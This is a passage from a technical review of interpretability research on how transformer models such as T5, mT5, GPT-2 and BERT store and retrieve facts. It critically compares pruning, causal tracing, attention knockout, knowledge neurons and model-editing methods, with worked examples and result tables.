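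Most of the changed answers were probably already wrong. The table covers every output, and T5-Large gets most questions wrong. If the experiment used T5-Large, and few wrong answers became right, then a 10-point drop means that about 10% of all outputs went from right to wrong. Encoder pruning changed 63% of all outputs, so about 53% were wrong answers that changed. The table therefore mostly reflects changes to wrong guesses, which may be easier to change than facts the model has learned well. Repeating the comparison on only the answers that were correct before pruning would avoid this problem.

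The decoder's structure could also explain part of the result. When the decoder generates the first token, its self-attention can attend only to the output's start marker, which the softmax gives a weight of 1 whatever the query and key. The heads can vary their attention across positions only from the second token onwards. Removing them should therefore mainly disrupt the continuation of a name, as in "Jason Fle", even if other parts of the decoder had found the entity.

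Damage to the encoder also spreads further, because all 24 decoder layers rely on its output for every token of the answer. Suppose a damaged encoder represents "Malaysia" as "Mauritania". A decoder that stored every capital would output "Nouakchott", which has no text in common with "Kuala Lumpur". This answer would count in the table as evidence that the encoder finds the entity, even though the damage only changed how the encoder represented the question.

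Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, examined the encoder without removing anything. They ran the decoder on the output of an intermediate encoder layer $i$ instead of the last one:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\bigl(f(\mathrm{Enc}(x)_i)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the normalisation that the encoder normally applies at the end. They asked Flan-T5, a T5 that Google trained further to follow instructions, for the capitals of all 193 members of the United Nations. The 3-billion-parameter version gave these outputs when asked for the capital of Colombia:

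| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 24 (the last) | bogota |

With normal capitalisation, all three model sizes tested got more capital cities right from an intermediate encoder layer than from the last, whereas the last layer did best when everything was in lower case. The encoder clearly does something that the decoder needs in order to answer the question rather than repeat it. But the complete decoder runs every time, so the encoder might have retrieved "Bogotá" by layer 12, or it might only have prepared the question so that the decoder could retrieve it.

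Langedijk and colleagues found stronger evidence that the decoder handles the form of the output. They trained a small encoder-decoder model to find values that make a logical formula true. When they gave its decoder random noise instead of the encoder's output, it still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order. This agrees with the part of the claim about T5 that concerns the decoder, though the model had only six encoder layers and six decoder layers and stored no facts about the world.

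Because Flan-T5 can repeat a question, an experimenter could test whether removing encoder heads makes it misread questions. The experimenter could remove heads until the model failed to name many capitals, then check whether it could still repeat the names of the countries. If it could, misreading would be a less likely explanation for the failures.

### Attention and feed-forward layers in compressed models

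Alkhaldi and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of their head-scoring experiments because they had concluded from the gradients that these layers don't store facts. Yet removing feed-forward layers from T5's encoder or decoder alone lowered exact match by 10 points. They describe this effect as smaller than the effect of removing heads, but in the decoder, removing feed-forward layers changed more answers than removing heads did (54% against 46%).

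In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) studied how making a model smaller affects its stored knowledge. They compared heads and feed-forward layers across encoder-only, encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. They set the individual weights with the smallest absolute values to zero rather than removing whole heads or layers.

When Namburi and colleagues pruned 30–50% of the weights, removing feed-forward weights harmed encoder-only models more than removing attention weights did. Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models were harmed more by the loss of attention weights, even though their feed-forward layers are larger. The researchers suspect that these feed-forward layers have more parameters than necessary.

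They also stored weights as 8-bit integers, which rounds them, and combined this with pruning. Their results for Flan-T5-Large, in per cent correct, were:

| Change | BoolQ | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.45 | 71.38 | 59.91 |
| Attention: rounding only | 86.15 | 71.60 | 58.96 |
| Attention: 20% pruned, then rounding | 85.60 | 72.14 | 58.64 |
| Attention: 40% pruned, then rounding | 41.07 | 66.16 | 49.57 |
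| Feed-forward: rounding only | 81.65 | 69.42 | 57.30 |
| Feed-forward: 20% pruned, then rounding | 81.90 | 69.53 | 55.96 |
| Feed-forward: 40% pruned, then rounding | 79.69 | 69.21 | 55.72 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 62.1 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

In the feed-forward layers, rounding caused most of the damage and pruning added little. Attention still worked after rounding and 20% pruning but failed badly at 40%. Which component seems more important therefore depends on whether the model is rounded or pruned.

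The low BoolQ score is weak evidence that the model lost facts. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so a model that had lost every fact could score 62.1% by always giving the more common answer. Always giving the less common one would score 37.9%, close to the 41.07% in the table. The damaged model may have become strongly biased toward one answer. None of the three tests requires the model to produce a name or a date, so they provide little evidence about closed-book exact match.

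T5 initializes the weights in $W_q$ at one-eighth the scale of those in $W_k$, which may also contribute to the collapse. If the pruning program ranks all the attention weights together, and the other matrices have weights on the same scale as $W_k$, then removing the smallest 40% would delete about 97% of $W_q$ and 21% of the rest. Removing the smallest 20% would delete about 57% of $W_q$. These figures are for untrained weights, and Namburi and colleagues don't report how much each matrix lost. The scaling can't explain everything, because pruning attention also did more damage than pruning feed-forward layers in decoder-only models, which have no such scaling.

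Namburi and colleagues blame cross-attention. They compressed self-attention and cross-attention separately and report that the results support this explanation. Michel and colleagues had found something similar in translation. Their model still produced reasonable translations with only 20% of the self-attention heads in its encoder or decoder, but removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads was catastrophic.

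### Backup components

A component can be important even if removing it alone causes only a small drop in performance. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of their translation model one at a time. Only 8 removals made a significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. But when they removed heads together from across the whole model, quality fell sharply once more than about 20% were gone. Many heads that seemed dispensable on their own must have been necessary in combination.

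This can happen in two ways. Two components may both contribute all the time, like the feed-forward layers in the made-up network from the beginning, or a backup component may contribute only after the main one is removed. Researchers have found backup heads in language models, and some call this kind of self-repair the "hydra effect". If a head normally adds 4 points to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1, later components have compensated for the other 3.

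A backup head that is inactive while the main head works has an output near zero, so its norm and gate gradient are also near zero. The pruning loop removes the least important heads first, so it will remove this backup early. Accuracy won't drop, but the model will then depend entirely on the main head. This could be one reason why accuracy stays steady at first and then falls suddenly.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such redundancy in the recall of facts. They tested two decoder-only models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, they searched for a minimal set of layers sufficient to process the name. In the layers outside the set, they replaced the activations for "Angela Merkel" with those from a prompt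 about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", it didn't need those layers to process the name. They then searched for a second set, this time allowing deeper layers.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average size of the first set, counting the embedding layer | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average position of its last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
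| Prompts with a different second set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average size of the second set | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average position of its last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For most facts, then, the model could produce the answer in more than one way. An experimenter who removed one layer from the first set might see no change and wrongly conclude that the layer plays no part in recalling the fact. The search extends each set greedily, one layer at a time, so it may miss further alternatives. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model uses the second set without intervention. No comparable search appears to exist for T5, where the encoder and decoder might divide the work differently.

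### General damage and specific facts

Removal can also make a component seem more important than it is. Suppose one number in a head's output is 11 for questions about Japan and 9 for questions about Malaysia. Only the difference of 2 carries information about the country, but later layers were trained on values near 10. Setting the output to zero shifts it by about 10 and may disrupt every answer. Replacing it with its average of 10 removes the information about the country while shifting the value by only 1. Ranking heads by the norm would place this one high because of the constant part.

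Testing whether a necessary head is specific to certain facts requires comparing questions that should depend on it with questions that shouldn't. If removing the head lowers accuracy on capitals by 12 points and on everything else by 11, the effect specific to capitals is 1 point. If accuracy on everything else drops by only 1 point, the specific effect is 11 points. When Alkhaldi and colleagues removed the most important heads from T5, accuracy fell much faster than when they removed random ones, so T5 depends on some heads more than others. But they removed at least 10% of the heads at a time and measured accuracy over whole datasets, so their results can't show whether any head matters more for capitals than for other answers.

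## Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run

Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores one internal activation to test whether that component alone can bring back the lost answer. Adding noise to a component or removing it can't test this, because those methods only show what happens when the component stops working and the rest of the model still works.

### Needed and sufficient components

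The made-up network from the beginning, in which an attention head supplies "Japan" to two feed-forward layers worth 4 points each, shows why the two directions can disagree. If noise makes "Japan" unreadable, neither feed-forward layer responds and the network outputs "London". Restoring components to their undamaged outputs gives the following:

| Restored in the damaged run | Score of "Tokyo" | Score of "London" | Output | Probability of "Tokyo" |
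|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | London | 0.047 |
| Either feed-forward layer | 4 | 3 | Tokyo | 0.731 |
| Both feed-forward layers | 8 | 3 | Tokyo | 0.993 |
| The attention head | 8 | 3 | Tokyo | 0.993 |

Removing either feed-forward layer from the working network left the output unchanged, but restoring either one is enough to bring "Tokyo" back.

If each layer adds only 2 points, the pattern reverses. The working network outputs "Tokyo" by 4 points to 3, and removing either layer changes the output to "London" by 3 to 2, so the network needs both. Restoring one layer in the damaged run gives "Tokyo" only 2 points, so the output remains "London". When only the output is checked, removal therefore finds components that have to work together but misses those that can stand in for each other, which restoration finds.

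Restoration doesn't separate storage from routing, however. The attention head brings the answer back completely, although it contains nothing about Tokyo.

### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing for decoder-only models. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. In the **clean run**, the model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle", and the program saves every activation.
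2. In the **corrupted run**, the program adds noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", the vectors that the model looks up for these tokens before its first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the **restored run**, the model reads the same noisy input, but at one layer and one token the program overwrites the activation with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

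If $o$ is the right answer and $h$ the restored activation, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the running total only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. They call the middle layers at this token the early site. Restoring activations in the final layers at the last token of the prompt also worked well, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. They call this the late site.

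They then restored the outputs of feed-forward or attention layers instead of the running total. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the early site, feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6, while attention mattered more at the late site. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject and attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

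### Tracing facts in mT5

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, by Fierro and colleagues, is the closest test of this account in a relative of T5. They traced mT5-xl, which has 3.7 billion parameters, with 24 layers each in the encoder and decoder, and was trained on text in 101 languages. They also traced two multilingual decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM.

The encoder of mT5 reads a statement with a marker in place of the missing word, such as "The capital of Japan is" followed by the marker. The decoder fills the gap, as mT5 learned to do in pre-training. The facts come from Wikidata, and most have several phrasings. Fierro and colleagues kept a fact if mT5 gave the exact answer for at least one phrasing, and chose at random among the phrasings that worked. This left 1,543 of 3,853 facts in English (40.0%) and 358 of 4,124 in Japanese (8.7%).

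They corrupted the subject with noise of three standard deviations of the subject tokens' embeddings and averaged the results over ten draws. They restored the running total one layer at a time, and attention or feed-forward outputs three layers at a time. Their main score was the change in the logit of the answer's first token. (The formula in the paper has the two logits in the wrong order, so a recovery would come out negative, but this is presumably a misprint.)

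Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect in both mT5 and GPT-2 XL, but in mT5 the early site spanned all the encoder layers. The first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. At mT5's late site, just before the final layers, both attention and feed-forward layers had strong effects, whereas attention dominated in GPT-2 XL.

Some of these differences probably follow from the architecture. In a decoder-only model, the last token attends to the subject's vector while that vector is still changing from layer to layer. Once the subject's information has moved to the last token, restoring the subject's vector no longer helps. The decoder of mT5 attends only to the encoder's final output, so restoring a vector in any encoder layer can still affect the answer. An effect throughout the encoder therefore doesn't mean that every encoder layer helps to recall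 the fact. Similarly, only the last subject token in GPT-2 XL can draw on the whole name, while any token in an encoder can, including the first.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention knockout tests when information about the subject reaches the token that produces the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it for decoder-only models. To stop token $i$ from reading token $j$, the program sets their attention logit to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers:

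$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{blocked}}(o) - P_{\text{clean}}(o)}{P_{\text{clean}}(o)}$$

Blocking one token's access to another tests whether the model needs the connection between them, rather than whether it needs a particular component. Geva and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words, which indicate what kind of fact is wanted, cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

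In mT5, Fierro and colleagues blocked cross-attention from the decoder's last token, four layers at a time. Information from the subject reached that token only after about layer 15. Information from the other words arrived throughout the decoder, peaking in the early layers and again in the later ones.

When a head's attention to a token is blocked, the softmax redistributes that token's weight to the others. If a head gives "Japan" 0.6, "capital" 0.3 and "the" 0.1, blocking "Japan" raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25. Some of the damage may come from this extra weight. The knockout could also underestimate how much the answer depends on the subject if the encoder has copied information about Japan to the position of "capital", where the decoder can still read it. Blocking the subject's tokens still hurts mT5's performance, which suggests that much of the information stays at those tokens.

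mT5 also did worse when the decoder's last token could not attend to itself, which made little difference in the decoder-only models. Fierro and colleagues suspect that this token keeps track of which gap the decoder is filling. If so, the effect belongs to the fill-in format and wouldn't appear when a fine-tuned T5 answers a question.

### Finding the layer that produces the answer

To find out which layers put the answer into the last token's vector, Fierro and colleagues used an extraction test, also from Geva and colleagues. They multiply a component's output by the embedding matrix $E$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $c^\ell$ is the output of cross-attention in layer $\ell$, an extraction event occurs when

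$$\arg\max\,(E\,c^{\ell}) = o$$

A layer's extraction rate is the share of facts for which the answer is the highest-scoring token in that layer.

Cross-attention had the highest extraction rates in mT5, with peaks at layers 19 and 22, and feed-forward layers contributed less. This fits the knockout result, since extraction peaks only after the subject's information has begun to arrive.

This strict test gives no credit to a layer that raises "Tokyo" by 5 points and "Japan" by 6, even if an earlier layer has already lowered "Japan". The test also doesn't show where the pairing of Japan with Tokyo comes from. The encoder's vector for "Japan" may already contain "Tokyo" for cross-attention to copy, or the value and output matrices of cross-attention may turn "Japan" into "Tokyo". Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in their decoder-only models often contain such mappings in their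 weights.

A further experiment on mT5 helps to separate the work of the encoder from that of the decoder. Fierro and colleagues saved the decoder's last-token vector from one prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed another. Suppose the saved vector comes from a prompt about the capital of France, and the current prompt is about the language of Germany:

| Output | What the inserted vector contributed |
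|---|---|
| German | Nothing that changed the answer |
| Paris | The finished answer |
| Berlin | The request for a capital, with the country taken from the current prompt |

In mT5, inserting the vector at about layers 15–21 produced outputs like "Berlin". The encoder had processed a statement about Germany's language, but its output still allowed the decoder to produce the capital, so the encoder's output did not determine a single answer.

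They also inserted vectors from English prompts into prompts in ten other languages, this time pairing prompts that asked for the same kind of fact about different subjects. In 20–38% of the pairs, depending on the language, mT5 gave the answer for the non-English prompt's subject, but in English. It gave the answer for the English prompt's subject in the other language in at most 1.1% of the pairs. The decoder's vector can therefore carry the output language before it contains the answer.

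### How this compares with T5

The results for both mT5 and T5 show that the encoder strongly affects which entity the model names. But this is only weak support for the claim by Alkhaldi and colleagues that the encoder finds the entity, because the decoder of any such model receives the question only through the encoder. The "Berlin" outputs count against a strict version of that claim. If the encoder alone found the entity and the decoder only spelled it, changing the decoder's vector shouldn't change the answer from a language to a capital. A weaker version, in which the encoder collects several facts about Germany and the decoder selects one, could still be true.

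That version would also explain why T5 is sensitive to noise in its queries. In cross-attention, the query is computed from the decoder's vector, which in mT5 carries the kind of fact the question asks for. A noisy query could therefore make the decoder read the wrong information about the right country.

The results seem to conflict over feed-forward layers, which tolerated noise best in T5 but had strong effects at the subject tokens in mT5. They also differ over cross-attention, which performs most of the final extraction in mT5, while Alkhaldi and colleagues saw no special pattern in the answers when they removed only cross-attention heads. However, the experiments differ in several ways.

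| | T5 (Alkhaldi and colleagues) | mT5 (Fierro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions, after fine-tuning | Statements with a gap, as in pre-training |
| Facts tested | Whole question sets, mostly answered wrongly | Only facts completed correctly |
| What counts as the answer | The whole answer, by exact match | Its first token, mainly by logit |
| Intervention on feed-forward layers | Noise in their outputs, or removal | Restoring clean outputs after noise in the input |

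The last row may explain the conflict over feed-forward layers. Restoration uses the layers' real outputs, whereas fixed-size noise may be too small to matter compared with a large running total. Scoring only the first token also leaves out most of what Alkhaldi and colleagues attribute to the decoder. When removing decoder heads changed "Jason Flemyng" to "Jason Fle", the answer failed exact match, but its first-token score would not have changed.

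Tracing T5-Large on its roughly 1,048 correct answers would remove most of these differences. For a three-token name, it would take 720 runs per question to restore the running total one token and one encoder layer at a time with ten noise draws, or about 750,000 runs in all. Choosing what to corrupt would be harder than for the Wikidata facts. For example, the answer to "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" depends on both the character and the film.

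### Reading out unfinished encoder layers

DecoderLens also tests sufficiency. It runs the decoder on the output of an intermediate encoder layer to show whether the encoder layers up to that point are enough to produce an answer.

T5's tokenisation of country names may explain why the best layer for naming capitals depended on capitalisation. The tokeniser splits 87 of the 193 names into several tokens when they are capitalised normally, and 188 when they are in lower case. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the encoder has to combine the pieces of a split name before it can retrieve the capital, which would explain why lower-case prompts need all 24 layers. They also interpret the difference as a sign that capitalisation changes where geographical knowledge is stored, but the same stored fact could become available later if the encoder needs more layers to recognise "colombia".

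Model size also matters. Flan-T5-Large repeats the question through a long run of encoder layers, while the 11-billion-parameter model gives the correct capital cities much earlier when the prompt has normal capitalisation.

A wrong output from an intermediate layer is harder to interpret than a right one, because earlier layers may represent the same information in a form that the decoder wasn't trained to use. Langedijk and colleagues call this problem representational drift. DecoderLens also can't show whether attention or feed-forward layers produced the information. Restoring one component at a time can show this, if the result doesn't depend too much on the experimenter's settings.

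### How settings and wording change the result

The noise has to be large enough to remove the answer. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure what any activation restored. But large noise can put the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler corruption that swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward layers at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

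Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in a smaller GPT-2. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads put 58% of their attention on "Mary", the right answer. When they swapped names, the heads kept this pattern with the roles exchanged. When they added noise instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. The noise had removed information and also disrupted how the heads work. They therefore recommend swapping whenever a similar subject with the same number of tokens is available.

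The score can change which token seems important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the run is corrupted with noise, the last subject token matters more than the middle ones if measured by probability, but less if measured by logit difference. The main score for mT5 is the logit of the answer alone, so a component that raised every city's logit by 4 points when restored would score high without helping the model choose Tokyo. The logit difference between two cities would stay the same.

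Restoring several layers at once can exaggerate a peak. In the version of the made-up network where each layer adds 2 points, restoring one layer raises the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.22 and restoring both raises it by 0.68, over one and a half times the sum of the separate effects. The layers don't interact, so the gap comes only from the softmax. Zhang and Nanda found a similar gap in GPT-2 XL, where windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. They typically found a gap of at least 20% with logit differences too, so the output softmax can't fully explain it. Their experiments covered only decoder-only models of up to 6 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on mT5.

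In a real model, too, restoring a component can bring back the answer even when another test suggests the component isn't needed. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of several decoder-only models. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the last subject token brought back much of the answer. But when they restored the running total and held these attention layers at their corrupted values, the recovery hardly shrank. In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, holding early feed-forward layers at their corrupted values reduced the recovery substantially.

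Choe and colleagues conclude that holding a layer at its corrupted values doesn't suppress attention strongly enough. When they zeroed the outputs of five neighbouring layers, attention again seemed more important than feed-forward layers in the Qwen-based models. Redundancy could also explain these results: if several attention layers can supply the information, restoring one is enough and disabling one does little, but disabling five together does harm.

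Even with fixed settings, rewording a fact can move the layer that tracing finds. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for tracing and editing facts and demonstrate it on GPT-2 XL. They traced three prompts that the model completes with "Paris":

| Prompt | Located layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
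| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle in Seattle, the located layer varied between 14 and 18. The results still fell in roughly the same region of a 48-layer model, but they come from a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues say firm conclusions would require a deeper investigation. If the tool restores ten layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues did for feed-forward outputs, the windows centred on layers 12, 16 and 20 all include layers 16 and 17.

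Such shifts could also affect averages over many facts. If the important layer differs between facts or phrasings, averaging turns several narrow peaks into one broad band. This may partly explain why the early site in mT5 covers the whole encoder. Tracing several phrasings of each fact separately would show whether it does.

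## Whether feed-forward layers hold the facts

Alkhaldi and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers "do not store factual knowledge", because these layers had almost no gradient and adding noise to them did the least harm. Much other research treats them as the main place where a transformer stores facts. The disagreement concerns more than half of T5-Large, since feed-forward layers contain about 403 million of its 770 million parameters.

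### A feed-forward layer as a memory

The case for storage starts from a way of rewriting the layer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy, gives each hidden unit $i$ a key $k_i$, which is its weights in the first matrix, and a value $v_i$, which is its weights in the second. Without the biases, the layer computes

$$m_i = \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

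The memory coefficient $m_i$ measures how well the input matches the key. Suppose attention has brought "Japan" to the position of "capital", and the resulting vector has a dot product of 4 with one key and −1 with another. The first unit then adds 4 times its value vector to the running total, and the second adds nothing because its product is negative. If the first value vector raises "Tokyo" by 1 point, the unit contributes 4 points to the right answer. T5-Large has 4,096 key-value pairs in each of 48 layers, or 196,608 in all.

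The formula resembles attention, but a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes them from the tokens in the question. The fixed weights are how a feed-forward layer can contribute "Tokyo" to the answer when the question doesn't contain the word. But an attention head also has fixed weights in $W_v$ and $W_o$, which could turn "Japan" into "Tokyo" too.

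Any two-matrix layer fits this description, even an untrained one, so the formula alone is not evidence that the layer stores facts. The 2020 paper conjectures that each key captures a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise calls knowledge retrieval one interpretation of the layer. Testing that interpretation requires finding particular units and particular facts.

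### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such units in BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. BERT filled the gap in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The facts covered 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 phrasings for each relation. To find the knowledge neurons for a fact, they went through four steps:

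1. They wrote the fact in several ways, leaving out the answer.
2. For each phrasing, they scored every hidden unit at the gap by integrated gradients, using the probability of the right answer.
3. They kept the units that scored above 20% of the highest score.
4. They kept only the units that passed for at least about 70% of the phrasings, and adjusted this threshold until a relation had 2–5 units per fact on average.

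The last step should remove units that respond to a particular wording. A comparison baseline used the same procedure but scored each unit by its activation.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Units per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Units shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Units shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability with the units set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
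| Change in the answer's probability with the units doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and BERT would often still give the same answer. (That 29.03 is also T5-Large's exact match score is a coincidence.)

The fall after suppression is weaker evidence than it looks. As the paper writes the formula, only one unit changes at a time. If its normal activation is $\bar w$ and $P$ is the probability of the right answer, then

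$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

This is exactly the drop in probability when the unit is set to zero. The procedure therefore selects units whose removal makes the answer less probable, so it is unsurprising that the answer's probability falls when the suppression test removes them. The small overlap between the units selected for different facts is more informative, because the procedure didn't guarantee it. If the units were general-purpose, the procedure would have selected the same ones for every relation.

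Dai and colleagues also measured the knowledge neurons' activation on sentences from the web. It averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the first half. But they hid the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so some of the difference may come from the kind of word BERT had to predict.

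They then tried to replace facts. If $t$ is the embedding of the old answer and $t'$ that of the new one, they changed the value vector of each selected unit to

$$v_i - t + 8t'$$

The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when the researchers changed the same number of random units. In another test, they erased whole relations by setting the value vectors of 20 units to zero. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 106.6% for that relation and 1.1% for others. Erasing work locations was less selective, with rises of 141.2% and 10.1%. These comparisons with other relations are better evidence of specific storage than worse performance on the target facts alone, though they concern kinds of fact rather than single facts.

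### Adding memory slots to T5

The most direct test on closed-book T5 adds new feed-forward units instead of searching the existing ones. In *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Jiang and colleagues added 3,072 units to the last feed-forward layer of T5-Base's decoder, doubling its width. They retrieved three Wikipedia documents for each question in a dataset and trained the model to restore names and dates missing from them. They froze the original T5 during this training, so only the new units' 5 million weights changed. They then fine-tuned the whole model on questions and answers.

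In addition to Natural Questions and WebQuestions, they used HEAD-QA, a set of biomedical questions. The scores are exact match on the validation questions.

| Model | Weights trained on the documents | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | HEAD-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | None | 26.3 | 29.9 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| T5-Base with new units | 5 million | 27.4 | 31.1 | 11.0 | 23.2 |
| T5-Base with new units | All 225 million | 26.9 | 31.9 | 11.0 | 23.3 |
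| T5-Large | None | 28.5 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 21.7 |

Training 5 million weights worked about as well as training all of them. It also left summarisation and translation scores unchanged, whereas training everything lowered them by 3.1 to 5.2 points.

About three quarters of the average gain comes from HEAD-QA, which has only 436 validation questions. Right answers there rose from about 16 to 48, too large a change to be chance. The gains on the other two sets are no larger than the standard error expected for independent scores, and the researchers report their best result on the same validation questions they used for tuning.

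Only the new units could change while T5 trained on the documents, so anything it retained from them had to be in those units. This is good evidence that feed-forward weights can store information that helps with closed-book questions. It doesn't show that they store it better than attention weights would. Testing that would require adding 5 million weights to an attention layer and repeating the training. The later fine-tuning also changed the whole model, so some of the gain may depend on other weights. Removing the new units after fine-tuning would show how much.

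Dai, Jiang and colleagues then examined what the units had learned. They multiplied 100 value vectors by the output embeddings to find each one's top token, and 85 of these tokens were entity names or dates, such as "Norway" or "1974". They skipped value vectors whose top token wasn't a complete English word. For 78 of 100 keys, at least two of the five questions that activated the unit most shared a recognisable theme, such as the language of Egypt. The examples fit the memory account well, but a comparison with random vectors and random groups of questions would make the percentages easier to interpret.

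### Editing BART and T5

Editing methods change a model's existing answer by changing its weights. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a hyper-network, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. Given a question and a new answer, it predicts an update that should change the model's answer to that question and leave its other answers alone. They applied it to a BART model fine-tuned for question answering and to a BERT model that checks facts.

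The hyper-network's updates tended to concentrate on a small subset of components. De Cao and colleagues suggest that it can serve as a probe for which components need to change. But its training favours changes with few side effects, so it may alter weights where a narrow change is easy rather than the weights that held the old fact. A plain gradient has no such bias, so there is no reason to expect the two methods to identify the same weights.

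Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, start from the gradient and transform it. For a weight matrix $W$, let $u_i$ be the input at token $i$ and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss on the output. The gradient of the matrix and the edit are

$$\nabla W = \sum_i \delta_i u_i^T \qquad\qquad \tilde\nabla W = \sum_i \tilde\delta_i \tilde u_i^T$$

Small auxiliary networks produce $\tilde\delta_i$ and $\tilde u_i$ from the originals. Working with these vectors takes much less computation than transforming a matrix with millions of entries. This method, MEND, worked on T5, BART, GPT and BERT models, and Mitchell and colleagues report that no other approach they tested effectively edited models with more than 10 billion parameters. *CommonsenseVIS* (2023), a tool for examining commonsense reasoning in language models, uses MEND and describes MEND's updates as changes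 to the feed-forward layers.

MEND shows why a small average gradient can mislead. If an experimenter moves $W$ by $\eta\,\delta u^T$, the layer's output for the same input changes by

$$\eta\,\delta\, u^T u = \eta\, \lVert u \rVert^2\, \delta$$

In T5-Large, the first feed-forward matrix has inputs of length 1,024. If their entries have a typical size of 1, then $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is about 1,000, and $\eta = 0.001$ is enough to move the output by about $\delta$, because many tiny changes in a consistent direction can add up to a large one. This removes a reason for excluding feed-forward layers, but it doesn't favour them, since the same holds for attention matrices.

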